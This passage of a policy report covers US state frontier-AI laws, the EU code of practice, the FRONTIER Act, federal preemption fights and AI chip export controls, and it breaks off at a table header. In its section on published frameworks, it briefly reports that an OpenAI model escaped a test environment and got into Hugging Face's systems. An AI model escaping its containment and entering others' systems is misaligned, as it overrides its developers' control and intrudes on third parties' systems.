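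The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, as did Elon Musk, and the CAIS Action Fund co-sponsored it. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as did several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Supporters of open models feared that developers would stop releasing weights if they could be sued for how other people used them.

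In his veto message, Newsom objected mostly to how the bill selected models. It covered only the largest and most expensive ones, which he thought could give the public a "false sense of security" about smaller models in risky settings. He said little about audits, shutdown or liability.

### What SB 53 kept

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. Its leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, recommended public information about safety practices, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and outside evaluation. SB 53 included most of these, but not outside evaluation.

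| Clause | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, signed 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety plan | Write it, follow it and publish a redacted copy | Kept, for large developers |
| Release of dangerous models | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Removed |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down all copies it controls | Removed |
| Reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Required | Removed |
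| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | Removed; an earlier draft of SB 53 had them from 2030 |
| Protection against theft of the model | Required | Large developers describe their protections in the safety plan |
| Checks on customers who rent large amounts of compute | Required of data-centre operators | Removed |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
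| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Only employees whose job is to handle serious safety risks |
| Penalties | Up to 10% or 30% of training cost when a violation causes harm | Up to $1 million per violation |

SB 53 also requires developers to publish a report with each new frontier model, describing its intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns. The 24-hour rule is less demanding than it may look, because the clause, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, tells developers to send those reports to the appropriate police or public safety agency only "as required by law".

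SB 53 still selects developers by compute, the feature Newsom had criticised, but it drops most of the clauses that companies had fought. Industry acceptance therefore explains the changes better than the veto message does. Newsom may still have been consistent, because a crude threshold does less harm when crossing it only brings paperwork.

The outcome also fits the idea that agreement between camps predicts adoption. SB 1047 divided people who wanted AI regulated, while SB 53 relies mostly on disclosure, which Narayanan and Kapoor count among their no-regret policies. But the companies and the diffusion camp both preferred the weaker law, so the California case can't show whether agreement between camps or company preference explains the outcome. The big companies had also been publishing safety plans voluntarily since 2023, so SB 53 mostly made an existing practice mandatory.

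### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version banned the release of models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended law closely follows SB 53. It drops the release ban and lowers the maximum fines to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations, but keeps the 72-hour deadline for incident reports. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

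Negotiators quietly dropped an audit requirement from New York's RAISE Act after months of heavy industry influence, according to *Show Your Work* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

Illinois kept the audit requirement that had failed in California and New York. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to AnIntent's *Illinois SB 315 Frontier AI Audits* (2026), which cites NBC News. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights says the technology industry lobbied fiercely against the bill, but that Anthropic and OpenAI did not take part.

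The three laws are very similar in most other respects. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common template, to which Illinois added audits and stronger internal whistleblower channels. Illinois also set the same maximum fines as New York. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the Illinois law takes effect in January 2027, but its audit requirement begins in January 2028.

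The Illinois audits check whether a company follows its own safety plan. A company that promises to test whether each model can help with bioweapons and skips a test would fail its audit, while one that promises only to "consider" such tests would pass if it considered them. A legal duty to follow published promises therefore gives companies a reason to promise less, unless the state also sets a minimum for what a plan must contain.

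Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty 2026, Capitol News Illinois). Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the result "essentially a national framework". That seems right for the published documents, since a company is unlikely to write a separate safety plan for each state.

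### The European code

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to document them. Companies whose models pose a "systemic risk", which mostly means the largest models, must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. The code of practice of July 2025 explains how to comply. Under its transparency chapter, companies fill in a form on each model's design, training data, energy use and other details. The European Commission can request the form, and businesses that build on the model receive part of it, but the public doesn't have access to it.

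More than 20 companies signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act.

The duties have applied since August 2025, a year before the Commission gained the power to impose fines. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum is $300 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation of SB 53.

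### What companies have published, and whether anyone has paid

Anthropic published its compliance framework shortly before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and other large developers published theirs around the same time. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law. Without the published framework, the group would have had no legal standard to cite.

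No company appears to have paid a penalty under SB 53 or the European rules by early December 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force. Little is known about incident reports, because California keeps them confidential and will publish its first anonymised summary in 2027.

An incident in July 2026 exposed a gap in California's SB 53. An OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and got into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face reported the incident first, and OpenAI gave its account five days later, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The law requires developers to report a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. OpenAI therefore probably had no duty to report the escape to the state, unless the model had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a much higher risk of catastrophe.

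### The FRONTIER Act

The House bill that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July would cover such an escape, because it would make a loss of control reportable even if nobody is hurt. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) quotes Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor, who mentioned a model that had broken out that same week and said this kind of incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

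Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out duties that grow with the size of the developer.

| Developer | Duties |
| --- | --- |
| Any developer above the compute threshold | Publish a report with each new frontier model; report serious incidents |
| Large developers, by revenue and AI spending | All of the above; publish and follow a safety framework; register; undergo a yearly compliance audit and publish a redacted version of it |
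| Very large developers, roughly five companies | All of the above; hire a licensed verifier for continuous assessment |

The bill's audits would work like those in Illinois, except that the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the frameworks. The verifiers would have a harder job, because they would judge whether the company's measures reduce catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. There is no agreed method for weighing the two, so the answer would depend a lot on the verifier. Developers would also choose their own verifiers and presumably pay them, as companies do with financial auditors. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, to report every year on whether verifiers are staying independent.

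A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could then suspend the model, including its use inside the company. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only on a new finding. Fines for breaking an order could reach $10 million per violation per day. Most other violations could bring fines of up to $1 million per day, so a company that published no framework for 30 days could owe $30 million.

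The June draft of the bill protected whistleblowers throughout the industry, but the July bill has no such clause. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that employees could still send confidential reports to the Commerce Department but would have no protection against losing their jobs. The bill would also create an office to run the system but authorise no money for it. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* says the office would have no special hiring authority, although it would have to write its main rules within 180 days.

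Reaction to the bill was mostly favourable among the people quoted in *What They’re Saying*, a press release from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he expected it to be hard to pass. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation praised it as light-touch regulation. The release leaves out critics, but these two supporters approach AI policy from quite different positions.

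OpenAI's position changed the most. On 9 September, its head of global affairs called for mandatory national safety rules and promised to keep supporting state laws until Congress acts (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). OpenAI also backed four California bills. Newsom signed two of them, SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up a framework for outside evaluation and audits, according to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). AB 1405 began as a register of auditors and SB 813 as a scheme for approving private verifiers that developers could choose to use, so neither originally imposed a duty on developers.

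On 15 September OpenAI's Chris Lehane endorsed parts of the FRONTIER Act at a roundtable in Washington. It was the first time OpenAI had supported a federal requirement for outside assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026). Two years earlier OpenAI had opposed a California bill that included audits. Its stated reason was that the federal government should make the rules, and the endorsement is consistent with that. A single federal rule would also spare OpenAI from following several state ones.

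The bill didn't get a vote despite the endorsement. Saxena found 11 committee-approved AI bills waiting for a House floor vote in September. House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills* lists ten bills from a single session, and most of the 11 probably came from it. At least two of those ten put no duties on AI companies. One directs NIST to write voluntary guidelines for federal data, and the other is the bill to make CAISI permanent.

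In a 19 November release carried by Targeted News Service, Trahan summarized an updated version of the FRONTIER Act and said the full text would follow. Bills that have not passed expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will have to start again unless leaders attach the act to a must-pass bill in December.

### Scores

Each cell lists the scores for the three scoring dates in order. The second column gives the number of camps that endorse each measure, counting companion documents.

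| Measure | Camps | US federal | US states | European Union | Britain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developers publish how they manage serious risks | 3 | 1 / ? / ? | 0 / 3 / 3 | 1 / 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 / 1 |
| The law protects whistleblowers at AI companies | 3 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 / 3 | 0 / 0 / ? |
| Developers report serious incidents | 2 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 / 3 | 0 / 0 / ? |
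| Independent auditors examine frontier models | 2 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 3 | 1 / 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 / ? |

Publication, incident reports and whistleblower protection became state law in 2025. Audits passed in one state after failing in two others. Congress has enacted none of the four measures. The FRONTIER Act includes audits, which two camps endorse, but omits whistleblower protection, which three endorse. If agreement between the plans had shaped the bill, it would more likely have included whistleblower protection and omitted audits.

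Several scores depend on coding choices. The federal 1 for publication reflects the voluntary commitments that the Biden White House obtained from AI companies in 2023, and it is unclear whether they still count under Trump. Britain's 1 reflects similar commitments that it announced with South Korea in 2024. The EU gets only a 1 for publication because the Act requires developers to inform the Commission, while publishing a summary is part of the voluntary code. The whistleblower row counts only AI-specific protections. Britain's general whistleblower law of 1998 also covers AI workers, and including it would give Britain a 3 throughout.

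The score of 3 for audits in the states is the easiest to dispute. It rests on one state, where the first audits are more than a year away and will check only whether companies kept their own promises. Congress could also override the requirement before any auditor starts work.

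## The attempts to override state AI laws

Congress could override the transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. From May 2025, Republican leaders in Congress, and later President Trump, repeatedly tried to stop states from regulating AI, but by 5 December 2026 no federal measure had overridden a state AI law.

Federal preemption is a useful test because the competing explanations predict different outcomes. The White House and much of the industry wanted it, so if companies usually get the laws they want, it should have passed. The plans barely supported it. It has no row in the coding table, and the nearest thing to an endorsement comes from Amodei, in the race camp. In a June 2025 newspaper article, he called a ten-year freeze on state laws too blunt but accepted that a federal transparency standard could later replace state ones. With only lukewarm support from one camp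 out of four, agreement between plans predicts that preemption would fail. That prediction was easy to get right, because Congress doesn't pass most AI bills, including popular ones such as the bill to make CAISI permanent.

### The ten-year freeze

The House made the first attempt in the Republicans' 2025 budget bill, which would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws that regulate AI models or automated decisions. California's SB 53, which Newsom had not yet signed, would have been unenforceable until 2035.

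The House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May 2025. The bill also covered taxes, health care and border security, so the vote is weak evidence of what members thought of AI. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for the bill, said afterwards that she had not known about the freeze and would have voted no, which would have defeated it.

Republicans chose a budget bill because it needs only a simple majority in the Senate instead of the usual 60 votes, but every clause in such a bill must have a real effect on federal spending or revenue. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas therefore rewrote the freeze on state AI laws as a funding condition. States that wanted a share of $500 million in new infrastructure money had to agree not to regulate AI.

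At the end of June, Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed to shorten the freeze to five years and to exempt laws on child safety and on copying people's voices or likenesses, as long as those laws did not burden AI unduly. Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in proposing to delete the clause. The Senate deleted it by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it.

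### Why the vote was so lopsided

Much of the opposition came from people Republican senators could not easily ignore. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked congressional leaders to remove the freeze because it would take away states' power to protect their residents. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had objected in May. Child-safety groups feared the freeze would block laws on chatbots and sexual deepfakes when Congress had little to replace them with.

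Blackburn also had a local reason. Tennessee had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI copies of their voices, and companies could have used the "undue burden" wording to challenge it. She wanted Congress to pass its own child-safety and privacy laws before it blocked the states' laws.

Hardly any of these objections concerned catastrophic risk or frontier models. The people who kept SB 53 possible were mostly defending other laws, which counts against the idea that agreement among the plans was decisive.

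The margin also exaggerates how many senators opposed preemption. Once Blackburn withdrew, the clause was going to lose, and few senators wanted to go on record supporting an unpopular freeze. Cruz himself voted to delete the clause, and a year later he was negotiating another bill to override state laws. The vote is good evidence only that the Senate would not accept a freeze with no federal rules in return.

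### The defence bill and the executive order

In November 2025 Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). House leaders considered attaching preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence act. Opponents pointed to preemption's defeat in the Senate that summer. The Tech Oversight Project's *ALERT* (2025) argued that "nothing has fundamentally changed" since then, except that more people had come to harm.

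The renewed push also worried officials who don't regulate frontier AI. According to IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*, the head of California's privacy agency said the proposals would take away rights that millions of residents already had. The state's privacy law includes rules on automated decisions, so a broad enough ban on state AI laws could have covered it. In early December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, conceded that the defence bill was the wrong place for preemption, and negotiators left it out of the bill.

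Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. A president cannot cancel a state law, so the order relies on pressure. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes its two main tools. The order required the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. States with "onerous" AI laws also lost access to the federal broadband money left over after they have paid for building networks.

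The task force has two main arguments, and neither looks strong against a transparency law. The first is that a state law unconstitutionally regulates commerce in other states. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it upheld a California law on how farmers in other states raise pigs for pork sold in California. The second is that existing federal rules override the state law, but Congress has passed few AI rules that a state law could conflict with.

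The order also directed officials to draft a preemption law for Congress that would spare state laws on child safety, a concession to the people who had defeated the freeze in July. On 20 March 2026, the White House published the resulting recommendations for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objected the same day.

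Trump's order had asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when a state law that makes developers alter truthful outputs conflicts with the federal ban on deceptive business practices. On 1 July 2026 the commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement, under which federal law would override a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. Congress never said this explicitly, so a court would have to infer it. EPIC replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law. A policy statement only sets out how an agency reads the law, so judges could disagree with it. The theory would probably not apply to SB 53, because publishing a safety plan doesn't change a model's outputs.

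No court appears to have ruled on the task force's arguments or the FTC's theory. Broadband Breakfast listed both as open questions on 29 November 2026. The closest case was in Colorado, where xAI and the Justice Department had sued the state over its AI Act. Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement on 14 May, before a judge could decide the case. The lawsuits may have helped to change the law, but they did not resolve any question about federal power.

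### The case for one national rule

Supporters of preemption point out that a developer trains one model and sells it everywhere. If California sets strict rules, the developer will probably follow them in Ohio too, where residents can't vote for California's legislators. Supporters also say that a large company can afford lawyers for 50 sets of definitions and deadlines while a start-up can't, and that the resulting delays would help China. National-security expertise is another reason for federal rules, since a state emergency office is badly placed to judge whether a model could help someone build a bioweapon.

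The point about political accountability is probably the strongest, because it holds even when the state law is a good one. 

Opponents of an override reply that state laws on frontier models differ little. The California, New York and Illinois laws follow a common template, and their thresholds exempt start-ups. Where the laws differ, a company can usually comply with all of them by following the strictest. For example, reporting every serious incident within 72 hours meets both New York's deadline and California's general limit of 15 days.

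The complaint is stronger against laws on how businesses use AI, in hiring for instance, because those laws reach small firms and define their terms differently. But the 2025 coalition cared most about laws on the use of AI, especially by children. Opponents also point out that states legislated because Congress had not. That is a good objection to a freeze with nothing in its place, but not to a bill that replaces state duties with federal ones.

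### Preemption in exchange for federal duties

Jay Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would support such a trade, according to LawAI. Lori Trahan agreed to do so, and wrote that the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos had persuaded her. Their June 2026 draft, the Great American AI Act, would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported.

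DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft's wording could override all three state frontier laws. The office of Rep. Lori Trahan said in *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that the draft would turn the leading state rules on transparency, audits and whistleblowers into national standards.

The FRONTIER Act, which the two introduced in July, has a narrower clause with no end date. Under Section 9(b) of the bill's text, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, states may not "adopt or enforce" laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

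- disclosure about catastrophic risks
- outside audits and verification
- incident reporting

States could still apply general laws, regulate the businesses that use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases. Their attorneys general could also opt in to receive companies' reports and sue for the federal penalties. The sponsor's summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the clause's targets.

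The bill doesn't say what "new" means, so a state could argue that a law already in force isn't new. The incident clause covers any AI model, while the federal duty to report covers only developers above 10^26 FLOP. A company that lost control of a smaller model would therefore have no federal duty to report the incident, and no state could impose one specifically on AI developers. State whistleblower protections seem to survive, since they fall outside the three areas. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected to the preemption clause.

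In September, Senators John Thune, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were negotiating a different trade. Their bill would have made developers guard against catastrophic risks and let the government block unsafe models, but it would also have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, which relays reporting by Reuters. The senators had not published any text.

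On 19 November Trahan proposed "floor preemption" for the FRONTIER Act. Federal law would set a minimum, overriding weaker state laws but leaving stricter ones in place. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, outlined a separate bill the same day. Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from her office.

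The table compares the two approaches, assuming the federal deadline for incident reports stays at 72 hours.

| State rule | July bill | Floor preemption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California: report incidents within 15 days | Falls | Falls |
| Invented: report incidents within 24 hours | Falls | Stands |
| Invented: report within 24 hours, but only for companies with over $10 billion in revenue | Falls | Unclear: faster, but covers fewer companies |
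| California: protect whistleblowers | Probably stands | Probably stands |

Someone would have to decide which law is stricter in cases like the third row, a question Broadband Breakfast lists as unanswered. A floor also wouldn't provide the uniformity that supporters of preemption want most, so the bill could lose OpenAI's support.

### Campaign money and the midterms

Both sides also spent heavily on the 2026 elections, mostly through super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts but may not coordinate with candidates. The largest, Leading the Future, supports light national rules. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) found $50.8 million in donations in the group's federal filings, including $12.5 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was another major donor. The group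 said it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, NOTUS (2026) reported, but that total includes affiliated nonprofits.

The other side also received industry money. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit with ties to three super PACs, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

Fortune (2026) reported that by late June the groups favouring stronger safety rules had spent nearly $28 million and their opponents $22 million. Leading the Future still had $31.5 million at the end of that month, so the balance of spending may have changed by November. Its candidates won all three Republican primaries it entered in early March, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). But Fortune concluded that across 35 elections AI companies were getting very little for their money. Researchers cited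 by Arizona Capitol Times (2026) said most of the advertisements didn't discuss AI, so the results are a poor guide to what voters think of preemption.

Democrats won the midterms and will control both chambers of Congress from January, though AI was rarely the main campaign issue (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*). Cruz will lose the chairmanship of the Senate Commerce Committee, and Republican leaders will no longer decide which bills reach a vote. A freeze on state AI laws that imposes no federal duties now has almost no chance of passing Congress.

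A strict federal floor would also be hard to pass, because Trump can veto it and most Senate bills will still need 60 votes. Until 3 January, Republicans could try to attach preemption to a must-pass bill. If neither a floor nor preemption becomes law, the state laws stay in force.

### Scores

Only the federal government can preempt state law, so the table has no other jurisdictions.

| Measure | Camps | 31 Dec 2024 | 31 Dec 2025 | 5 Dec 2026 | Notes |
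| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Federal law overrides state AI laws | At most 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Reversed in July 2025, when the Senate deleted the freeze; now stalled |
| Federal officials sue states or withhold money over their AI laws | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | Executive Order 14365 |
| Federal law sets a minimum and stricter state laws stand | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Outlines from individual members of Congress only |

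The first row scores 1 because the White House and the FTC have made official proposals. Someone who counted Executive Order 14365 as preemption would give the row a 2, but the order itself overrides no state law. A zero for a camp means that the coder found no endorsement, and a second coder might find one in a companion document.

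## Export controls on AI chips

Three camps supported export controls on AI chips. The controls were in force before any of the plans appeared, so agreement between the plans can't explain why they exist, though it could explain how strict they have been since. American officials tightened the controls in 2022 and 2023, loosened them in 2025 and tightened them again in November 2026, all without a new act of Congress.

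### How a control works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence for exports that could harm national security. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules and decides on applications. Before selling an AI chip abroad, a company has to check how powerful the chip is, where it is going and who controls the buyer.

BIS measures a chip mainly by its total processing performance (TPP). TPP is how many trillion operations the chip can do each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 does about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. The main limit has been 4,800 since 2022.

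Exporters need a licence to send a chip above the limit to China or any other country under a US arms embargo (BIS's Country Group D:5). Since 2023 they have also needed one to supply companies headquartered in those countries, wherever the chips are delivered. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS refuses nearly every application, while under case-by-case review it weighs each sale. Officials can therefore reopen or close a market by changing the review policy, without changing any performance limit.

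The rules also cover goods that never enter the United States. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but a Taiwanese company makes the most advanced ones. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip made abroad needs an American licence if its maker used certain American technology or equipment. Foreign products that merely contain American parts are normally exempt if those parts make up a small enough share of the value.

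### Ways round the rules

The simplest way around the controls is to redesign the chip. The October 2022 rule covered a powerful chip only if it also exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia slowed that connection to 400 on one of its chips, renamed the chip the A800 and kept selling it to China. It also slowed the connection on the H100 and called that version the H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model.

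The October 2023 rule dropped the connection test, which brought both chips under the controls. It also added a limit on performance density, a chip's TPP divided by its area, so that sellers couldn't avoid the TPP limit by using many smaller chips. Nvidia responded with the H20, whose TPP of about 2,370 was just below a new limit of 2,400. The H20 is much slower than the H100 at training, but its memory is faster, so it is good at running trained models.

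Smugglers use front companies or resell chips through third countries. Chinese companies can also rent chips in data centres abroad, such as in Malaysia. For years this renting was mostly legal, because the controls covered shipping chips but not using them remotely.

### Four years of changes

| Date | Step | Legal form | Direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2022 | Licences for the fastest, best-connected chips going to China | Agency rule | Tighter |
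| October 2023 | Connection test dropped, density test added, more countries covered | Agency rule | Tighter |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule sets up worldwide licensing | Agency rule, with most duties due in May | Tighter on paper |
| April 2025 | H20 needs a licence for China | Letter to Nvidia | Tighter |
| May 2025 | BIS says it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Announcement | Looser |
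| July–August 2025 | H20 licences promised; government to get 15% of the revenue | Deal with Nvidia and AMD | Looser |
| December 2025 | Trump allows H200 sales to China for a 25% share | President's announcement | Looser |
| January 2026 | H200-class chips move to case-by-case review | Agency rule | Looser |
| November 2026 | Licences for overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies | Agency rule | Tighter |

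The AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into tiers. Close allies could buy chips almost freely, most other countries faced caps, and arms-embargoed countries remained shut out. The rule also controlled exports of some model weights. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client alert, describes protests from industry and US partners before the Trump administration dropped the rule. BIS promised a replacement but took 18 months to issue one, during which companies couldn't be sure which parts of the old guidance still applied.

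In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly on stock it could no longer sell. By July officials were promising licences, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from these sales. The government published no regulation on the arrangement that summer. Critics pointed out that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The reversal led to few sales because Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20.

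The H200 was a much bigger concession, because it is roughly as fast as the H100 and about seven times as fast as the H20. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), BIS required sellers to show that exports would not reduce supply to American customers, that Chinese buyers screened their own users, and that the chips had passed independent tests in the United States.

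### How many chips China got

Licensing data are normally secret, but on 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the 2018 act to publish them. Over the six months from December 2025, companies asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China and BIS approved more than 879,000, about a quarter, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

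Far fewer chips seem to have arrived in China than the US approved. EconoTimes noted that the licensing tables are labelled "Approved, not shipped". In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told the committee that there had been "very few" deliveries. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping them.

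If chips average 40% of their top speed, the 75,000 H200s that BIS approved for Alibaba could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP, the American threshold for a frontier model, in about 39 days. The same run would take more than nine months with 10,000 H200s.

Chris McGuire, a former US official, called it "astonishing" that more than 30% of the chips sent to China had gone to companies the Pentagon links to the Chinese military. That share is correct for approved chips, since Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD account for 272,000 of the 879,000. But the records don't show that those chips were delivered. McGuire's complaint about how carefully BIS reviewed the applications applies whether or not the chips were delivered.

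### The rule on overseas data centres

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets rented chips. An exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will supply "significant" computing to companies from China or another D:5 country. Significant means more than 12 million TPP, counted across any data centres linked to work as one.

Each H100 has a TPP of about 16,000, so the limit is about 750 H100s. At 40% of top speed, those chips would need about five months to match the 4 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-R1, and more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP. So the limit should prevent a Chinese company from training a frontier model on one overseas cluster, but it would still allow training a model similar to the best Chinese model of early 2025.

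Data centres already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The licence requirement also applies when a data centre takes on Chinese customers after buying the chips, and the usual exemption for foreign products with few American parts doesn't apply. Morrison Foerster warns that BIS makes "contestable" claims about whether earlier rentals were legal. One exemption covers "commercial recommender systems", the software that picks products or videos for users. The same chips could train a language model, so the exemption depends on data centres checking what their customers do.

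BIS now also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it considers the risk of diversion there too high. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the seller files reports. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), the text of the rule, calls the data-centre control "a logical extension of existing controls". It also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights, which BIS had never enforced.

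The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chair, John Moolenaar, welcomed the rule and said that China had used such loopholes "for years".

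### Nvidia, Megaspeed and the change of mood

The rule came out during a scandal about Nvidia. The US government suspects Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips, of helping China obtain restricted ones. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) gives the official chronology. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents inspected Megaspeed's Singapore site. The Justice Department then took over the criminal case.

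The case became a national scandal in early November 2026, when reports emerged of a past romantic relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. US authorities suspect her of spying for China, which Beijing denies. Jensen Huang resigned, but Nvidia reinstated him by the end of the month. House Democrats have asked whether Nvidia contacted investigators and whether officials halted the inquiry. The Justice Department's public statement alleged no wrongdoing by Nvidia or Commerce officials.

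On 12 November the House speaker, Mike Johnson, said that a consensus was developing in Congress on limiting chip exports to China, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* reported that within two weeks many Republicans were predicting a bill, possibly with enough votes to override a veto. Trump said on 20 November that the United States was "not allowing data centers to go into other countries", then admitted that he hadn't briefed his own officials about this. The rule in force the day before allowed such data centres under licence.

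### Four bills and the defence act

| Bill | What it would do | In the leaders' deal for the fiscal 2027 NDAA? |
| --- | --- | --- |
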